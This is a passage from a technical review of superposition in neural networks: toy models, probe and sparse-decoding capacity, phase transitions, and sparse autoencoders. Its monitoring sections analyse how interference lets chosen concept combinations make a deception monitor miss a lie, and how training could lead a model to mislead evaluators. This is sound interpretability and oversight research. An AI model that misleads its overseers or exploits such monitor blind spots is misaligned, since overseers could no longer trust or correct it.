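Stronger evidence comes from small networks trained on fully known tasks. *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 inputs separately. Under the usual squared error, the network computed the ReLU for only half of the inputs. Under the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors much more heavily, it handled all 100 about equally well. Its loss was about 26 times lower than that of the best solution that didn't share neurons. Shi and colleagues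 also report that each input used 5 to 7 neurons and each neuron handled 10 to 12 inputs. Moving one input's pattern of activity onto another's neurons made the second input's output the largest, as expected if inputs are encoded by patterns across shared neurons.

In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) found a similar dependence on the loss in 400 small networks. Training with squared error produced codes in which linear readout could fail as soon as two concepts were active. With the fourth power of the error, about 10 concepts could safely be active at once at a width of 400. Language models train on neither loss, so it is unclear how much of their computation takes this form.

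### A readable concept that the model does not use

Hänni and colleagues proved that even a layer with random weights makes every pairwise AND of its inputs linearly readable if it is wide enough. A probe that can read an AND therefore doesn't show that the network learned to compute it. To read a given pair, the probe adds the outputs of the neurons that the two concepts push in the same direction and subtracts the outputs of those they push in opposite directions. When both concepts are present, the first group receives inputs that are larger in magnitude, and the ReLU turns this into a higher average output.

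A model needs nothing extra to make a combination readable, but it needs weights in a later layer to act on one, and the counting argument limits how many combinations can have those weights. A successful probe for "French and dog" may therefore have found a combination that the model never uses. Hänni and colleagues suggest this as an explanation for Marks's (2024) finding that probes could read arbitrary "exclusive or" combinations of concepts from language models.

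Hänni and colleagues distinguish concepts that a linear boundary can separate, even if only by a tiny margin, from those whose readings stay within a small error of 0 or 1. They construct two concepts that are separable in the first sense, but whose AND remains linearly inseparable after any single additional layer of neurons. Perfect probe accuracy on two concepts therefore does not guarantee that the model can combine them in its next layer.

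Suppose a monitor reads "this is a test" and "the request is dangerous" from a model's activations. Both readings may be accurate, and so may a probe for the two together. But the probe doesn't examine the weights that determine whether the model behaves differently when both are true. To find out, a researcher has to change one of the concepts in the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

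## The toy model of superposition: which concepts get a direction at all

So far, every concept has had a direction. But each extra direction interferes with the others, so a network trained to minimise its average error may do better by leaving some concepts out. If a layer leaves out a concept, a probe cannot read it there and later layers cannot use it. Capacity here means the number of concepts whose directions have an appreciable length after training.

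### The model and its loss

Elhage and colleagues studied this trade-off in a very small network. Its input x is a list of M numbers, one for each concept. Each number is usually zero, and otherwise it is a random strength between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into N activations, with N smaller than M, and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx, and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column w_i of the matrix W is the direction of concept i. The network uses this direction to write the concept into the activations and to read it back. The bias b_i shifts the reading, and a negative bias lets the ReLU remove small false signals.

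Training minimises the average of

L = Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²,

where the importance I_i sets how much an error on concept i counts. The researchers choose it. In a language model, its nearest counterpart is how much knowing the concept improves the model's predictions. After training, the length of w_i shows what happened to the concept. A length near 1 means that the network represents it, and a length near 0 means that the network has dropped it.

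Without the ReLU, the best network represents the N most important concepts at right angles and drops the rest. With the ReLU, the result depends on sparsity. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 20 concepts and 5 dimensions, making each concept 30% less important than the one before. When all the concepts were always active, the five most important each got a dimension and the other 15 were not represented. As concepts became active less often, more of them got directions by sharing dimensions. Sharing began among the less important concepts and spread to the most important.

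### Two concepts in one dimension

The smallest case has two concepts and one dimension. The network can represent only the first concept, only the second, or both in opposite directions. Suppose each concept is active with probability p, the first has importance 1, and the second has importance I, which is at most 1.

If the network drops the second concept, its best guess is a constant, and the loss is I(p/3 − p²/4). If the two concepts share the dimension, there is no error when only one is active. When both are active they partly cancel, and each reading is too low by the smaller of the two strengths. The average square of that error is 1/6, so the loss is (1 + I)p²/6. Sharing is therefore better when

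p < 4I/(2 + 5I).

For two equally important concepts, sharing a dimension is better than dropping one concept if each is active less than 57% of the time. If the second is a tenth as important as the first, the limit falls to 16%. If it is ten times as important, the limit is also 16%, but above that the network drops the first concept instead of the second. Sharing is always better if the concepts are sparse enough, because the loss from sharing falls as p², where p is the probability that each concept is active, and the loss from dropping a concept falls only as p.

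Elhage and colleagues drew this as a phase diagram, with importance on one axis and sparsity on the other, and trained ten networks for each point. The trained networks showed the same sharp boundaries as the calculation. At a boundary between dropping and sharing, the length of the second vector jumps from 0 to 1. The lowest possible loss is continuous there, but its slope changes abruptly, so the transition is first-order.

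"Toy Models of Superposition" describes another first-order transition, with five concepts in a plane. When each concept was active 5% of the time, their vectors formed a regular pentagon. As one concept became rarer, the other vectors moved towards its vector. At a critical frequency, the rarer concept's vector collapsed to zero and the other four formed two pairs of opposite vectors.

### How concepts divide the dimensions

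To measure how much of a dimension each concept gets, Elhage and colleagues defined its fractional dimension as

D_i = ‖w_i‖⁴ / Σ_j (w_i·w_j)².

The sum includes concept i itself. A concept at right angles to all the others has D = 1, each of two concepts that point in opposite directions has D = ½, and a dropped concept has D = 0. In networks with 400 equally important concepts and 30 dimensions, the values of D clustered at fractions that match simple shapes, such as ¾ for a tetrahedron and ⅖ for a pentagon.

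Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, proved that the fractional dimensions add up to at most N. Let F = WWᵀ, so that the sum in the definition equals w_iᵀFw_i. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

‖w_i‖⁴ ≤ (w_iᵀFw_i)(w_iᵀF⁺w_i),

where F⁺ is the inverse of F within the space that the vectors span. Therefore D_i is at most w_iᵀF⁺w_i. Added up over all concepts, these upper limits equal the number of dimensions that the vectors span, which can't exceed N. In 3,200 toy networks with 1,024 concepts and widths from 16 to 512, the total came close to N nearly every time.

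A layer's concepts share a fixed number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions and a million concepts, each concept gets 0.004 dimensions on average. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) analyses training as the allocation of this capacity. In the best allocation, a slight increase in capacity would reduce the loss equally for every concept that has part of a dimension, since otherwise moving capacity from one to another would reduce the loss. If each increase in a concept's capacity helps less than the one before, as it does for sparse concepts in the toy model, many concepts share dimensions. If each increase helps more, the best allocation gives some concepts whole dimensions and others nothing.

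Sharing also makes the readings easier to attack. Elhage and colleagues searched for the small input changes that would most damage the output. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable to such changes, and this vulnerability closely tracked the number of concepts per dimension.

The Welch bound limits how little the directions can overlap. Take M vectors of length 1 and put all their dot products in an M × M matrix. The diagonal entries are all 1, so the eigenvalues add up to M, and at most N of them are nonzero. The squares of all the entries add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when N eigenvalues are equal, and is then M²/N. Subtracting the M diagonal entries and averaging over the remaining M(M − 1) gives

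average squared overlap ≥ (M − N)/(N(M − 1)).

The largest overlap must be at least the square root of this. It equals the square root only in special arrangements where every pair overlaps by the same amount, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) notes.

When M is much larger than N, the minimum is close to 1/N, the average for random directions. Arranging the directions carefully can eliminate the worst overlaps but hardly reduce the average. A large network can therefore reduce total interference only by representing fewer concepts or by filtering the interference out when it reads them.

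### Many interchangeable concepts

Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024), in *The Persian Rug*, solved the model for large numbers of equally frequent and equally important concepts. They let the network use different directions for writing and reading, but large trained networks still treated all the concepts almost identically. In a network with 512 concepts, each active 4.5% of the time, a concept's effect on its own reading averaged 1.29 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and every bias was close to −0.18. The concepts' effects on each other's readings looked like random noise.

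In a large network of this kind, the total interference on a reading is approximately Gaussian. Only three numbers then affect the loss: the strength of the signal, the bias and the variance of the interference. The first two can take any value, but an argument like Welch's shows that the variance, relative to the signal, is at least

(p/3 − p²/4)(M/N − 1).

For sparse concepts and M much larger than N, this is about k/(3N), where k = pM is the average number of active concepts. Cowsik and colleagues also built a matrix by hand from a regular pattern of +1 and −1, which looks like a Persian rug when plotted. This matrix reached the minimum variance and its loss matched that of the trained networks, so the exact directions don't matter as long as these three numbers are right.

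A network with almost no dimensions has a loss of about p/3 per concept, the same as if it represented no concepts. Once N is much larger than k, the loss falls to the order of p·k/N, ignoring logarithmic factors. Most of the remaining error is in the strengths of the active concepts. Identifying which concepts are active is easier, which helps a monitor that only has to detect whether a concept is present.

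### From partial to full representation

In Cowsik and colleagues' solution, every concept gets a direction of the same length. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, found that this fails when the network is too narrow. They trained networks with 10,000 equally important concepts. On average, 50 concepts were active in each input, with strengths between 0 and 2. Every concept started with a random direction of length 1.

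In narrow networks, training divided these identical concepts into two groups. The vectors in one group kept a length of order 1, and those in the other shrank almost to zero. Within each group, the lengths were nearly equal. Only chance could determine which concepts lost their directions. Fewer concepts lost their directions in wider networks, and above a critical width all 10,000 had vectors of nearly the same length.

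To count the represented concepts, Guo and colleagues used

r = (Σ_i s_i²)² / Σ_i s_i⁴,

where s_i is the length of w_i. If 3,000 vectors have the same length and the other 7,000 are zero, r is 3,000. The order parameter is r/M, the represented fraction. It rises continuously with the width and reaches 1 at the critical width, so the transition is continuous. The narrow networks also used superposition, since r was always larger than N.

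| | Below the critical width | Above the critical width |
|---|---|---|
| Vector lengths | Two groups, one near zero | One group |
| Represented fraction r/M | Less than 1 | 1 |
| Main source of loss | Dropped concepts | Interference |
| Effect of more active concepts | Loss grows as k | Loss grows roughly as k² |
| Effect of more width | Loss falls slowly | Loss falls roughly as 1/N |

This result is compatible with the abrupt changes that Elhage and colleagues found, because the two describe different quantities. In a large network, the represented fraction changes smoothly, while individual concepts have vectors near zero or of order 1, with almost nothing in between. Average performance could therefore improve or decline gradually while the direction for a particular concept appeared or disappeared abruptly. Guo and colleagues did not observe this in a single concept, however, because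 they trained a separate network at each width.

The evidence that this is a phase transition in the physicist's sense is good but incomplete. A sharp transition requires N and k to be large, and M to be much larger than both. Physicists also expect larger fluctuations near a continuous transition, but when Guo and colleagues repeated some settings ten times, the variation in r/M rose only mildly just below the transition.

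### Where the critical width comes from

The critical width comes from comparing the squared error from dropping a concept with the squared error from representing it. Dropping a concept adds its full squared strength to the error whenever it is active, an average of 4/3 if strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 2.

If the network represents the concept, the cost comes from interference:

1. About k other concepts are active, and their overlaps of about 1/√N give the interference a variance of (4/3)(k/N).
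2. The concept is absent from most inputs, so the network needs a negative bias to suppress false readings. The best bias is about √(2 log(M/k)) standard deviations below zero, or 3.3 for Guo and colleagues' numbers.
3. This bias also lowers the reading when the concept is present. The network can compensate for part of the loss by lengthening the vector, but because strengths vary, a quarter of the squared error remains. That leaves a cost of (2/3)(k/N) log(M/k) each time the concept appears.

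The two costs are equal when N = ½ k log(M/k). At that width, though, it isn't yet worth representing every concept, because each new one also interferes with all the others. This doubles the effective cost, and the critical width becomes

N* ≈ k log(M/k).

With k = 50 and M = 10,000, this is 50 × log 200, or about 265.

The doubling also explains why the transition is continuous. The total loss from interference grows as r², while the total loss from dropped concepts falls linearly with r, so their sum is a parabola, and the best r is at its minimum. As the width increases, this minimum moves smoothly towards larger r until it reaches M.

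The constant in front of k log(M/k) is less reliable than the form of the law. The derivation assumes weak interference, but at N = 265 the interference has a standard deviation of about 0.5. A bias of 3.3 standard deviations would exceed the average strength of an active concept. The formula also predicts that the critical width rises when strengths vary more, but it fell in the experiments. Guo and colleagues got the right trend by minimising the loss numerically. In their main experiment, the trained networks represented every concept at widths of 350 and above, so the estimate of 265 is at least close.

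The number of active concepts, k, affects the estimate much more than the total number, M. Raising M from 10,000 to a million with k = 50 increases the estimate only from 265 to about 495. Raising k to 500 as well increases it to about 3,800. The same expression, k log(M/k), appears in compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements.

### Frequent concepts come first

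Some real concepts occur much more often than others. Guo and colleagues therefore ranked their concepts from most to least frequent and made the frequency of the i-th proportional to i^(−ε). At ε = 0, all concepts are equally frequent, and larger values make the frequencies more unequal. In most of these experiments, an average of 10 concepts were active. At ε = 0.2, the most frequent concept was about five times as frequent as the average.

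Networks below the critical width were more likely to represent the frequent concepts, and concepts gained directions roughly in order of frequency as the width grew. The critical width was higher than for equally frequent concepts, because a network needs extra width before the rarest ones are worth representing. The total loss was lower, however, because the network could give more space to the most frequent concepts.

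Even when every concept had a direction, frequent concepts got larger shares of the dimensions. The variance of the interference on a concept is inversely proportional to its share, so the readings of frequent concepts needed less filtering, and their biases were closer to zero.

Concepts divide clearly into represented and dropped only up to about ε = 1. At ε = 2, vector lengths varied smoothly from frequent to rare concepts. Word frequencies in natural language roughly follow a power law with an exponent near 1. If concept frequencies do too, rare concepts might have weak directions instead of none.

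### Could a safety-relevant concept lack a direction?

A language model might rarely encounter some of the concepts that matter most for safety, such as an intention to mislead its overseers. If the model is below its critical width, the toy model suggests that such a concept could have no direction. A probe then could not detect the concept, however many labelled examples the researcher collected. Separately, a sparse autoencoder may fail to learn a rare concept that the model does represent.

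Rarity alone is a weaker reason for dropping a concept than it seems. Dropping a rare concept causes little error, but so does representing it, because it rarely appears and so rarely interferes with anything. In the comparison above, frequency cancels from both sides except inside the logarithm. A concept present in one input in a million is 5,000 times rarer than those in Guo and colleagues' main experiment, but it would need only about 2.6 times the width if it had the same share of the dimensions as other concepts. The actual disadvantage is larger, since trained networks give rare concepts smaller shares.

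Importance also matters, though Guo and colleagues made all their concepts equally important. Importance here means how much a concept matters to the model's loss, not to a safety researcher. Whether someone is lying may have a large effect on what they say next, so a model that predicts text could benefit from representing lies even if they are rare. A common but unimportant concept may be less likely to be represented, because representing it brings little benefit and interferes with other concepts every time it appears.

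Correlations between concepts weaken the inference further. Most of these calculations treat concepts as independent, but deception tends to occur with things such as goals, secrets and descriptions of what someone else believes. Elhage and colleagues found that their networks tended to place correlated concepts at right angles when there was room, which reduces interference between concepts that often appear together. When there wasn't enough room, two concepts could merge into one direction representing their sum. In one experiment, six concepts formed three pairs whose members were always active together. When the concepts were rarely active, each had its own direction, next to its partner's. As they became more frequent, the two directions in each pair gradually merged into one.

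A probe could therefore partly read a rare concept through a more common one, but it could not separate the two. If "the speaker is lying" had merged with "this text is about deception", a probe for lying would also respond to honest discussions of deception. Deception probes do partly fire on such text, although poorly chosen training examples could also cause this.

Later training can also change which concepts have directions. A concept's frequency and importance depend on the training data, and the data in reinforcement learning may differ greatly from the text the model first learned from. If misleading an evaluator often led to higher rewards, the concept of misleading an evaluator would become more frequent and more important, and the model might develop a direction for it that it had lacked. A researcher who found no such direction before this training would have to look again afterward.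 The toy experiments can't predict how quickly the direction would develop, because each network in them learned from scratch on data whose statistics never changed.

In the toy model, a dropped concept leaves no trace in the activations, so a monitor can't read it and later layers can't use it to plan a deception. The greater risk may be harmful behaviour that doesn't depend on the concept the monitor looks for. For example, a model could mislead people by repeating phrases that earned high rewards, without representing them as misleading.

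### Which side of the transition language models are on

The evidence suggests that language models represent most of their concepts. Liu, Liu and Gore examined four families of open language models in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), which Guo and colleagues cite. They found the models in strong superposition, where all concepts have directions and the directions overlap. Squared overlaps fell in inverse proportion to width, as they would for nearly random directions. The models' loss also fell roughly in inverse proportion to width, as in the toy model above its critical width. The Chinchilla scaling law, a widely used formula for how loss depends on model size and training data, fits the same pattern.

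Narrower models may be too narrow to represent every concept. According to Guo and colleagues, Sarkar and Deka (2026) trained small models to imitate a larger language model. Below a critical width that grew as k log(M/k), the small models' loss stopped falling at a floor, which Sarkar and Deka attributed to dropped concepts.

Under plausible assumptions, the formula also puts large models in the regime where every concept gets a direction. If a layer of width 4,096 has a million concepts, k log(M/k) stays below the width as long as fewer than about 545 are active at once. With ten million concepts, the limit is about 405. These figures are rough because nobody knows M or k for a language model, and the toy model has a much simpler task.

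None of this shows that a particular rare concept has a direction. Liu, Liu and Gore used vocabulary tokens as their concepts, and a language model has an output vector for every token by design, but none reserved for an abstract concept such as deception. The loss doesn't show whether a rare concept has a direction either, because it is an average. Dropping a concept that appears in one input in a million would add only about a millionth to the toy model's total squared error, far too little to notice in a scaling curve.

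## Linear and sparse readout: how many concepts a monitor can read at once

The toy model does not guarantee that a concept has a direction. Even when a concept has one and a researcher has found it, other active concepts interfere with the reading. Capacity here is the largest number k of concepts that can be active at once while a given method still reads each of them within a stated error. It depends on the method and on whether the method must work for every combination of active concepts or only for typical ones.

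### Representing a concept and reading it

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation, the model used so far, means that the activation y is a sum of concept directions a_j, each multiplied by the concept's strength z_j. Linear accessibility means that each concept i also has a fixed probe vector b_i for which b_i·y is within ε of the true strength z_i.

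Concept j adds z_j(b_i·a_j) to the reading of concept i. Interference therefore depends on the overlap between concept i's probe, b_i, and concept j's direction, a_j, not on the overlap between the two directions. If the directions for "cat" and "happy" are 45° apart, a cat probe at right angles to the happy direction still reads "cat" without interference from "happy". Garg and colleagues construct a case in which all the directions nearly coincide and every probe still works, though this requires long vectors.

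How wide must a layer be if the probes have to work for every combination of up to k active concepts, with strengths between −1 and 1? One way to get an upper bound is to give each concept a random direction and use the same vector as its probe. Since the largest overlap among M random directions is about √(4 log M / N), a width of 4 log M/μ² is enough to keep every overlap below about μ. At worst, k active concepts then add kμ to a reading. Setting μ = ε/k gives a sufficient width of

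N = 4k² log M / ε².

The square appears because each overlap has to shrink as 1/k, while random overlaps shrink only as 1/√N.

Garg and colleagues also proved that no other choice of directions and probes does much better. The width must be at least of order (k²/log k) log(M/k). Their proof has four steps:

1. Put all the products b_i·a_j in an M × M matrix. Its diagonal entries are close to 1, and its rank is at most N.
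2. A theorem of Noga Alon says that a matrix with ones on the diagonal and tiny entries elsewhere has a high rank. If N is too small, every group of M/(4k + 1) concepts must therefore contain a pair with interference above ε/k.
3. Draw a line between the members of every such pair. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and lines, guarantees so many lines that some probe picks up more than ε/k from each of 2k other concepts.
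4. At least k of those 2k concepts push the reading the same way. An input in which these k are fully active produces an error above ε.

The same lower bound holds for yes-or-no concepts, where a probe's output only has to fall on the correct side of a threshold. Adding a ReLU or any other increasing function after the probe doesn't improve the growth rate, because it can't reverse the order of two inputs' scores.

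### Solving for the active concepts

Unlike a fixed probe, a sparse decoder uses the fact that only a few concepts are active. For each input, it searches the M known directions for a few that add up to the activation. The standard version, ℓ1 minimisation, picks the combination that reproduces the activation with the smallest sum of absolute strengths. Ordinary optimisation software can solve this problem efficiently.

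With suitable directions, ℓ1 minimisation recovers every combination of k concepts exactly at a width of order k log(M/k). Directions are suitable if any weighted sum of up to 2k of them has nearly the length it would have if they were at right angles. Two different combinations of k concepts then can't produce the same activation, because their difference would be a weighted sum of at most 2k directions with length zero. Random directions have this property with high probability. The three directions at 120° lack it, because they sum to zero when weighted equally.

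For a million concepts with 10 active, k log(M/k) is about 115, and the two expressions for linear readout give about 500 and 1,400. All three figures leave out constants, which can be large. For example, at an error of ½, the explicit construction above needs about 22,000 dimensions. The lower bound for graded strengths holds only when ε exceeds k^1.5·√(5/M), which is 0.07 here.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) makes the same comparison with 100 active concepts and gets about 920 dimensions for sparse decoding and 20,000 for linear readout. A common layer width, 4,096, lies between the two. The 20,000 is a rough estimate, not a proven minimum, because its constant is unknown and the condition on ε would require an error above 2.2.

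### Typical combinations and false alarms

The k² comes from requiring the readout to work for every combination of k active concepts. In a typical combination, overlaps with random signs mostly cancel, as in the Hopfield network, and leave interference of about √(k/N) instead of k/√N. The width then needs to grow only in proportion to k. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions on Sparsity Pattern Recovery* (Fletcher, Rangan and Goyal, 2008) proves that a simple method can find the active set at a width of order k log(M − k), by correlating noisy data with each random direction and keeping the k largest results. At a fixed noise level, no method can improve on that growth rate.

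Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, gives explicit constants. If the directions are random and the active set is fixed in advance, all M readings are within ε with probability at least 1 − δ once

N ≥ 2k log(2M/δ) / ε².

For 10 active concepts out of a million, an error of ½ and a 1% chance of failure, this is about 1,530 dimensions, compared with 22,000 for the construction that covers every combination. In simulations with 40,000 trials per setting, the failure rates approached a Gaussian estimate as failures became rare.

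The same Gaussian estimate gives a monitor's false-alarm rate. Suppose that every active concept has strength 1, the directions are random, the width is 4,096, and an alarm goes off when a reading exceeds ½. The reading of an absent concept is pure interference, with a standard deviation of √(k/N). Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2017), in *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks*, derived the corresponding signal-to-noise ratio, √(N/k), and found that it does not depend on how the entries of the random vectors are distributed. The false-alarm rate is H(½√(N/k)), where H is the Gaussian tail probability:

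| Active concepts | Standard deviation of interference | False-alarm rate per absent concept | False alarms among a million absent concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.11 | 3 in a million | 3 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.07% | about 690 |
| 200 | 0.22 | 1.2% | about 11,800 |
| 400 | 0.31 | 5.5% | about 55,000 |

Increasing the number of active concepts, k, from 50 to 200 multiplies the false-alarm rate per token by nearly 4,000. If errors at different tokens were independent, a monitor for a single concept would raise at least one false alarm in about 0.3% of 1,000-token transcripts at k = 50, and in half of them at k = 100.

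The rate changes steeply with k/N, but it is the same smooth function at every layer width, so this is not a phase transition. Stricter standards, such as allowing no false alarms at all, do have a threshold. For a monitor watching a million concepts, the expected number of false alarms passes one at about 45 active concepts, and this threshold becomes sharper as M grows.

The monitor misses present concepts at almost the same rate as it falsely reports absent ones, because interference is as likely to lower a reading as to raise it. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. With 200 active concepts, a threshold of 0.7 cuts false alarms from 1.2% to 0.08% but raises misses to about 9%.

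Many language models rescale activations to a fixed length before the next computation. Vompa points out that rescaling changes signal and interference by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. However, rescaling does affect how a fixed threshold performs. Suppose an operator sets the threshold at half the signal strength on rescaled inputs with 50 active concepts. On inputs with 200 active concepts, each concept's signal is half as strong, so its average reading equals the threshold. The monitor then misses half of the active concepts, but the false-alarm rate stays at 3 in a million and would not reveal the problem.

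### Chosen combinations

An unlucky or deliberately chosen combination of concepts can cause a much larger error than these averages. Among a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the eight that most strongly oppose the direction for lying each overlap with it by about −0.07. If all eight concepts are fully active, they lower the reading for lying by about 0.56, so an alarm set at ½ misses the lie. Fifty randomly chosen concepts would cause a miss only about 3 times in a million.

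A real text might not be able to activate eight such concepts together, since not every combination of concepts can occur. But training a model against a monitor might favour activations that the monitor misreads, and the worst-case bound is relevant in that case. Better probes could reduce the interference from particular combinations, but they can't change the nearly quadratic growth in k, according to Garg and colleagues' lower bound.

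Directions in real networks are not random either. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which may have similar directions because they often occur together. This overlap helps a monitor when both concepts are present, but not when it reads a phrase such as "Christmas in July". A monitor may therefore do better than the estimate for random directions on familiar combinations of concepts and worse on unusual ones.

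### What a weak score can hide

In an example from Shi and colleagues, two concepts share one dimension, and the activation is the first concept minus the second. Each concept accounts for half of the activation's variance, so a linear readout explains at most half of the variance in either concept. A ReLU readout is wrong only when both concepts are active. If each is active with probability p, at strength 1, the ReLU leaves a share p/(1 − p) of each concept's variance unexplained. This share is 11% when each concept is active 10% of the time, and 1% when each is active 1% of the time.

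A low linear score therefore doesn't show that a concept is absent. In this example, the limit of one half applies to reconstructing the concept's strength linearly, not to detecting its presence. A linear probe that raises an alarm when the activation exceeds ½ makes exactly the same detection errors as the ReLU.

In a large layer the two kinds of score can differ greatly. Shi and colleagues show that if M concepts are uncorrelated and equally variable, linear readouts explain on average at most N/M of their variance, which is 0.4% for a million concepts and a width of 4,096. Yet with 50 active concepts, the probes in the table above make only 3 errors in a million. The scores differ because interference is small but present in every input, while each concept is active in only one input in 20,000, so over all inputs the interference has far more variance than the concept.

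The ratio N/M also appears in comparisons between networks. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, calculated that two networks that represent the same concepts in independent random directions score only about N/M on standard linear measures of similarity. Decoding the concepts first raised the similarity to nearly 1 if the layers were wide enough for sparse recovery.

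A probe can also fail because its training examples left out a combination of concepts. Suppose the three directions at 120° again represent "lying", "mentions a dog" and "in French", and the training texts include each concept alone, lies about dogs, French texts about dogs and texts with none of the three, but no lies in French. The linear probe for lying with the largest margin classifies every training text correctly, with its threshold at 0.43. But it gives a lie in French a score of 0, the same as a text with none of the concepts, so it misses the lie. A different linear probe would have worked, but nothing in the training data favoured it. A sparse decoder that is given the three directions, and restricted to non-negative strengths, returns "lying" and "in French" without needing an example that combines them.

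Barin-Pacela and colleagues found the same contrast in larger simulations. Linear probes that were perfect on the combinations of concepts used in training failed on new combinations, while an ℓ1-based decoder given the true directions recovered the active concepts almost perfectly at every scale tested. That result depends on having the true directions, which are not known for any language model.

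### Where sparse decoding breaks down

Unlike the false-alarm rate, the success of ℓ1 decoding has a sharp threshold. The threshold comes from the geometry of the cross-polytope, which in three dimensions is an octahedron. Each combination of active concepts and their signs corresponds to one face of an M-dimensional cross-polytope. Projecting the cross-polytope into N dimensions pushes some of its faces into the interior, and ℓ1 decoding recovers exactly those combinations whose faces stay on the surface.

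Donoho and Tanner (2005), in *Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension*, calculated when faces start to disappear, for random directions and no noise. When M is much larger than N, nearly all combinations survive if

N > 2k log(M/N),

and most are lost if N is smaller. For every combination to survive, N > 2e·k log(M/(N√π)) is enough, where e is 2.718. A guarantee for every combination therefore costs a factor of about e in width, compared with the extra factor of nearly k that linear readout has to pay. The difference is larger when superposition is mild. With two concepts per dimension, nearly all combinations survive up to k = 0.385N, but all of them survive only up to 0.089N.

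Applied to a million concepts in 4,096 dimensions, the formulas give these limits:

| Readout | Standard | Active concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, random directions | Every combination read within ½ | 4 guaranteed |
| Linear, random directions | Fewer than one false alarm expected in a random combination | about 45 |
| ℓ1 decoding, no noise | Every combination recovered exactly | about 150 |
| ℓ1 decoding, no noise | Nearly every combination recovered exactly | about 370 |

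The figure of 150 is somewhat too high because the formula behind it converges slowly. It is also only a sufficient condition. *Living on the edge* (2013) notes that, for the case where k grows in proportion to M, nobody had proved that recovery of every combination has a sharp threshold.

The threshold for typical combinations is better supported, and it doesn't depend on the directions being Gaussian. Donoho and Tanner (2009), in *Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry*, solved nearly three million recovery problems with eight other kinds of matrix, including some with strong internal structure. Success rates fell from nearly 1 to nearly 0 around the same place for all of them, within a band that narrowed as 1/√M. Small differences between the matrices faded as the problems grew. Some structured directions behave differently, most obviously when they are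 all identical, so we can't assume the threshold holds for a trained network.

### The hard region

ℓ1 decoding can fail even though the activation still determines the answer. Krzakala, Mézard and colleagues (2011), in *Statistical-physics-based reconstruction in compressed sensing*, mapped this gap for problems in which k, N and M grow in proportion. If strengths vary continuously and there is no noise, k + 1 dimensions are enough in principle, because an exhaustive search would find only one set of k directions that fits. But the time that search takes grows exponentially with M.

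They compared ℓ1 decoding with belief propagation, an efficient algorithm that repeatedly updates its estimate of each concept's strength and the uncertainty of that estimate. When 400 of 1,000 concepts are active, with Gaussian strengths, slightly more than 400 dimensions contain enough information to determine the strengths. Belief propagation needs about 590 dimensions to recover them, and ℓ1 decoding needs more. The range between 400 and 590 dimensions is called the hard region.

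A replica calculation explains why. It gives the probability of finding a candidate solution at each distance from the truth. Above 590 dimensions, this probability rises steadily towards the true solution, so the algorithm reaches it. Below 590, a second peak appears far from the truth and traps the algorithm, much as a supercooled liquid stays liquid below its freezing point because no crystal has started to form. The peak at the true solution remains the higher of the two until the number of dimensions falls to 400.

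Krzakala and colleagues removed the trap by designing the measurements so that one block of the signal was easy to solve, and the solution then spread from block to block. This brought the algorithm close to the theoretical limit, but a monitor can't use this method because training has already fixed the model's directions. Belief propagation also lost nearly all its advantage over ℓ1 when the strengths were ±1 but the algorithm used a Gaussian prior.

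Language models probably have a far smaller share of their concepts active. For yes-or-no concepts that are very sparse, Reeves, Xu and Zadik (2019), in *The All-or-Nothing Phenomenon in Sparse Linear Regression*, proved that the information itself appears abruptly. Let each entry of the directions have variance 1, and let each dimension carry noise of variance σ². The critical width is

N* = 2k log(M/k) / log(1 + k/σ²).

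Above this width, the best possible decoder identifies almost all the active concepts, and below it no decoder can identify more than a negligible fraction. Efficient methods are known to work only at a greater width, which *High-Dimensional Regression with Binary Coefficients. Estimating Squared Error and the Phase Transition* (2017) gives as (2k + σ²) log M for ℓ1-based methods. With a million concepts, 50 of them active, and a signal with ten times the variance of the noise, the first width is about 410 and the second about 1,450. Both formulas are meant for much larger systems, so the gap is only approximate.

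Nobody has proved that efficient decoding is impossible in this gap. The main evidence for impossibility comes from *Sparse High-Dimensional Linear Regression. Algorithmic Barriers and a Local Search Algorithm* (Gamarnik and Zadik, 2017), which shows that the structure of the set of good candidate solutions changes at the width where efficient methods start to work, up to a constant factor. Below that width, two good candidates overlap either a lot or only a little, so an algorithm that improves its guess in small steps can get stuck. At a large enough multiple of that width, even a simple local search finds the true set.

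The hard region may matter less for concepts that the model itself uses, because its later layers are also limited to efficient computation. But Vompa notes that transformers can carry out iterative sparse decoding, so a model could pack its concepts more densely than linear readout allows. A monitor limited to linear probes would then miss concepts that the model can use.

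## Sparse autoencoders: whether unknown concepts can be found

Every readout in the last section starts from known directions. A researcher studying a trained language model has only its activations, and has to work out both the directions and the active concepts from them. Statisticians call this problem dictionary learning. Capacity here is the number M of concepts whose directions the researcher can recover from P unlabeled activations.

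The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder. Given an activation y, it computes a strength c_i for each direction d_i in its dictionary, then adds up the directions to get a reconstruction y′:

c_i = ReLU(w_i·y + b_i), and y′ = Σ_i c_i d_i.

Training minimises the average of

‖y − y′‖² + λ Σ_i c_i.

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength, as ℓ1 minimisation does, and is meant to keep most strengths at zero. Researchers call each learned direction a feature, even before they know whether it matches a concept.

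### How many activations are enough

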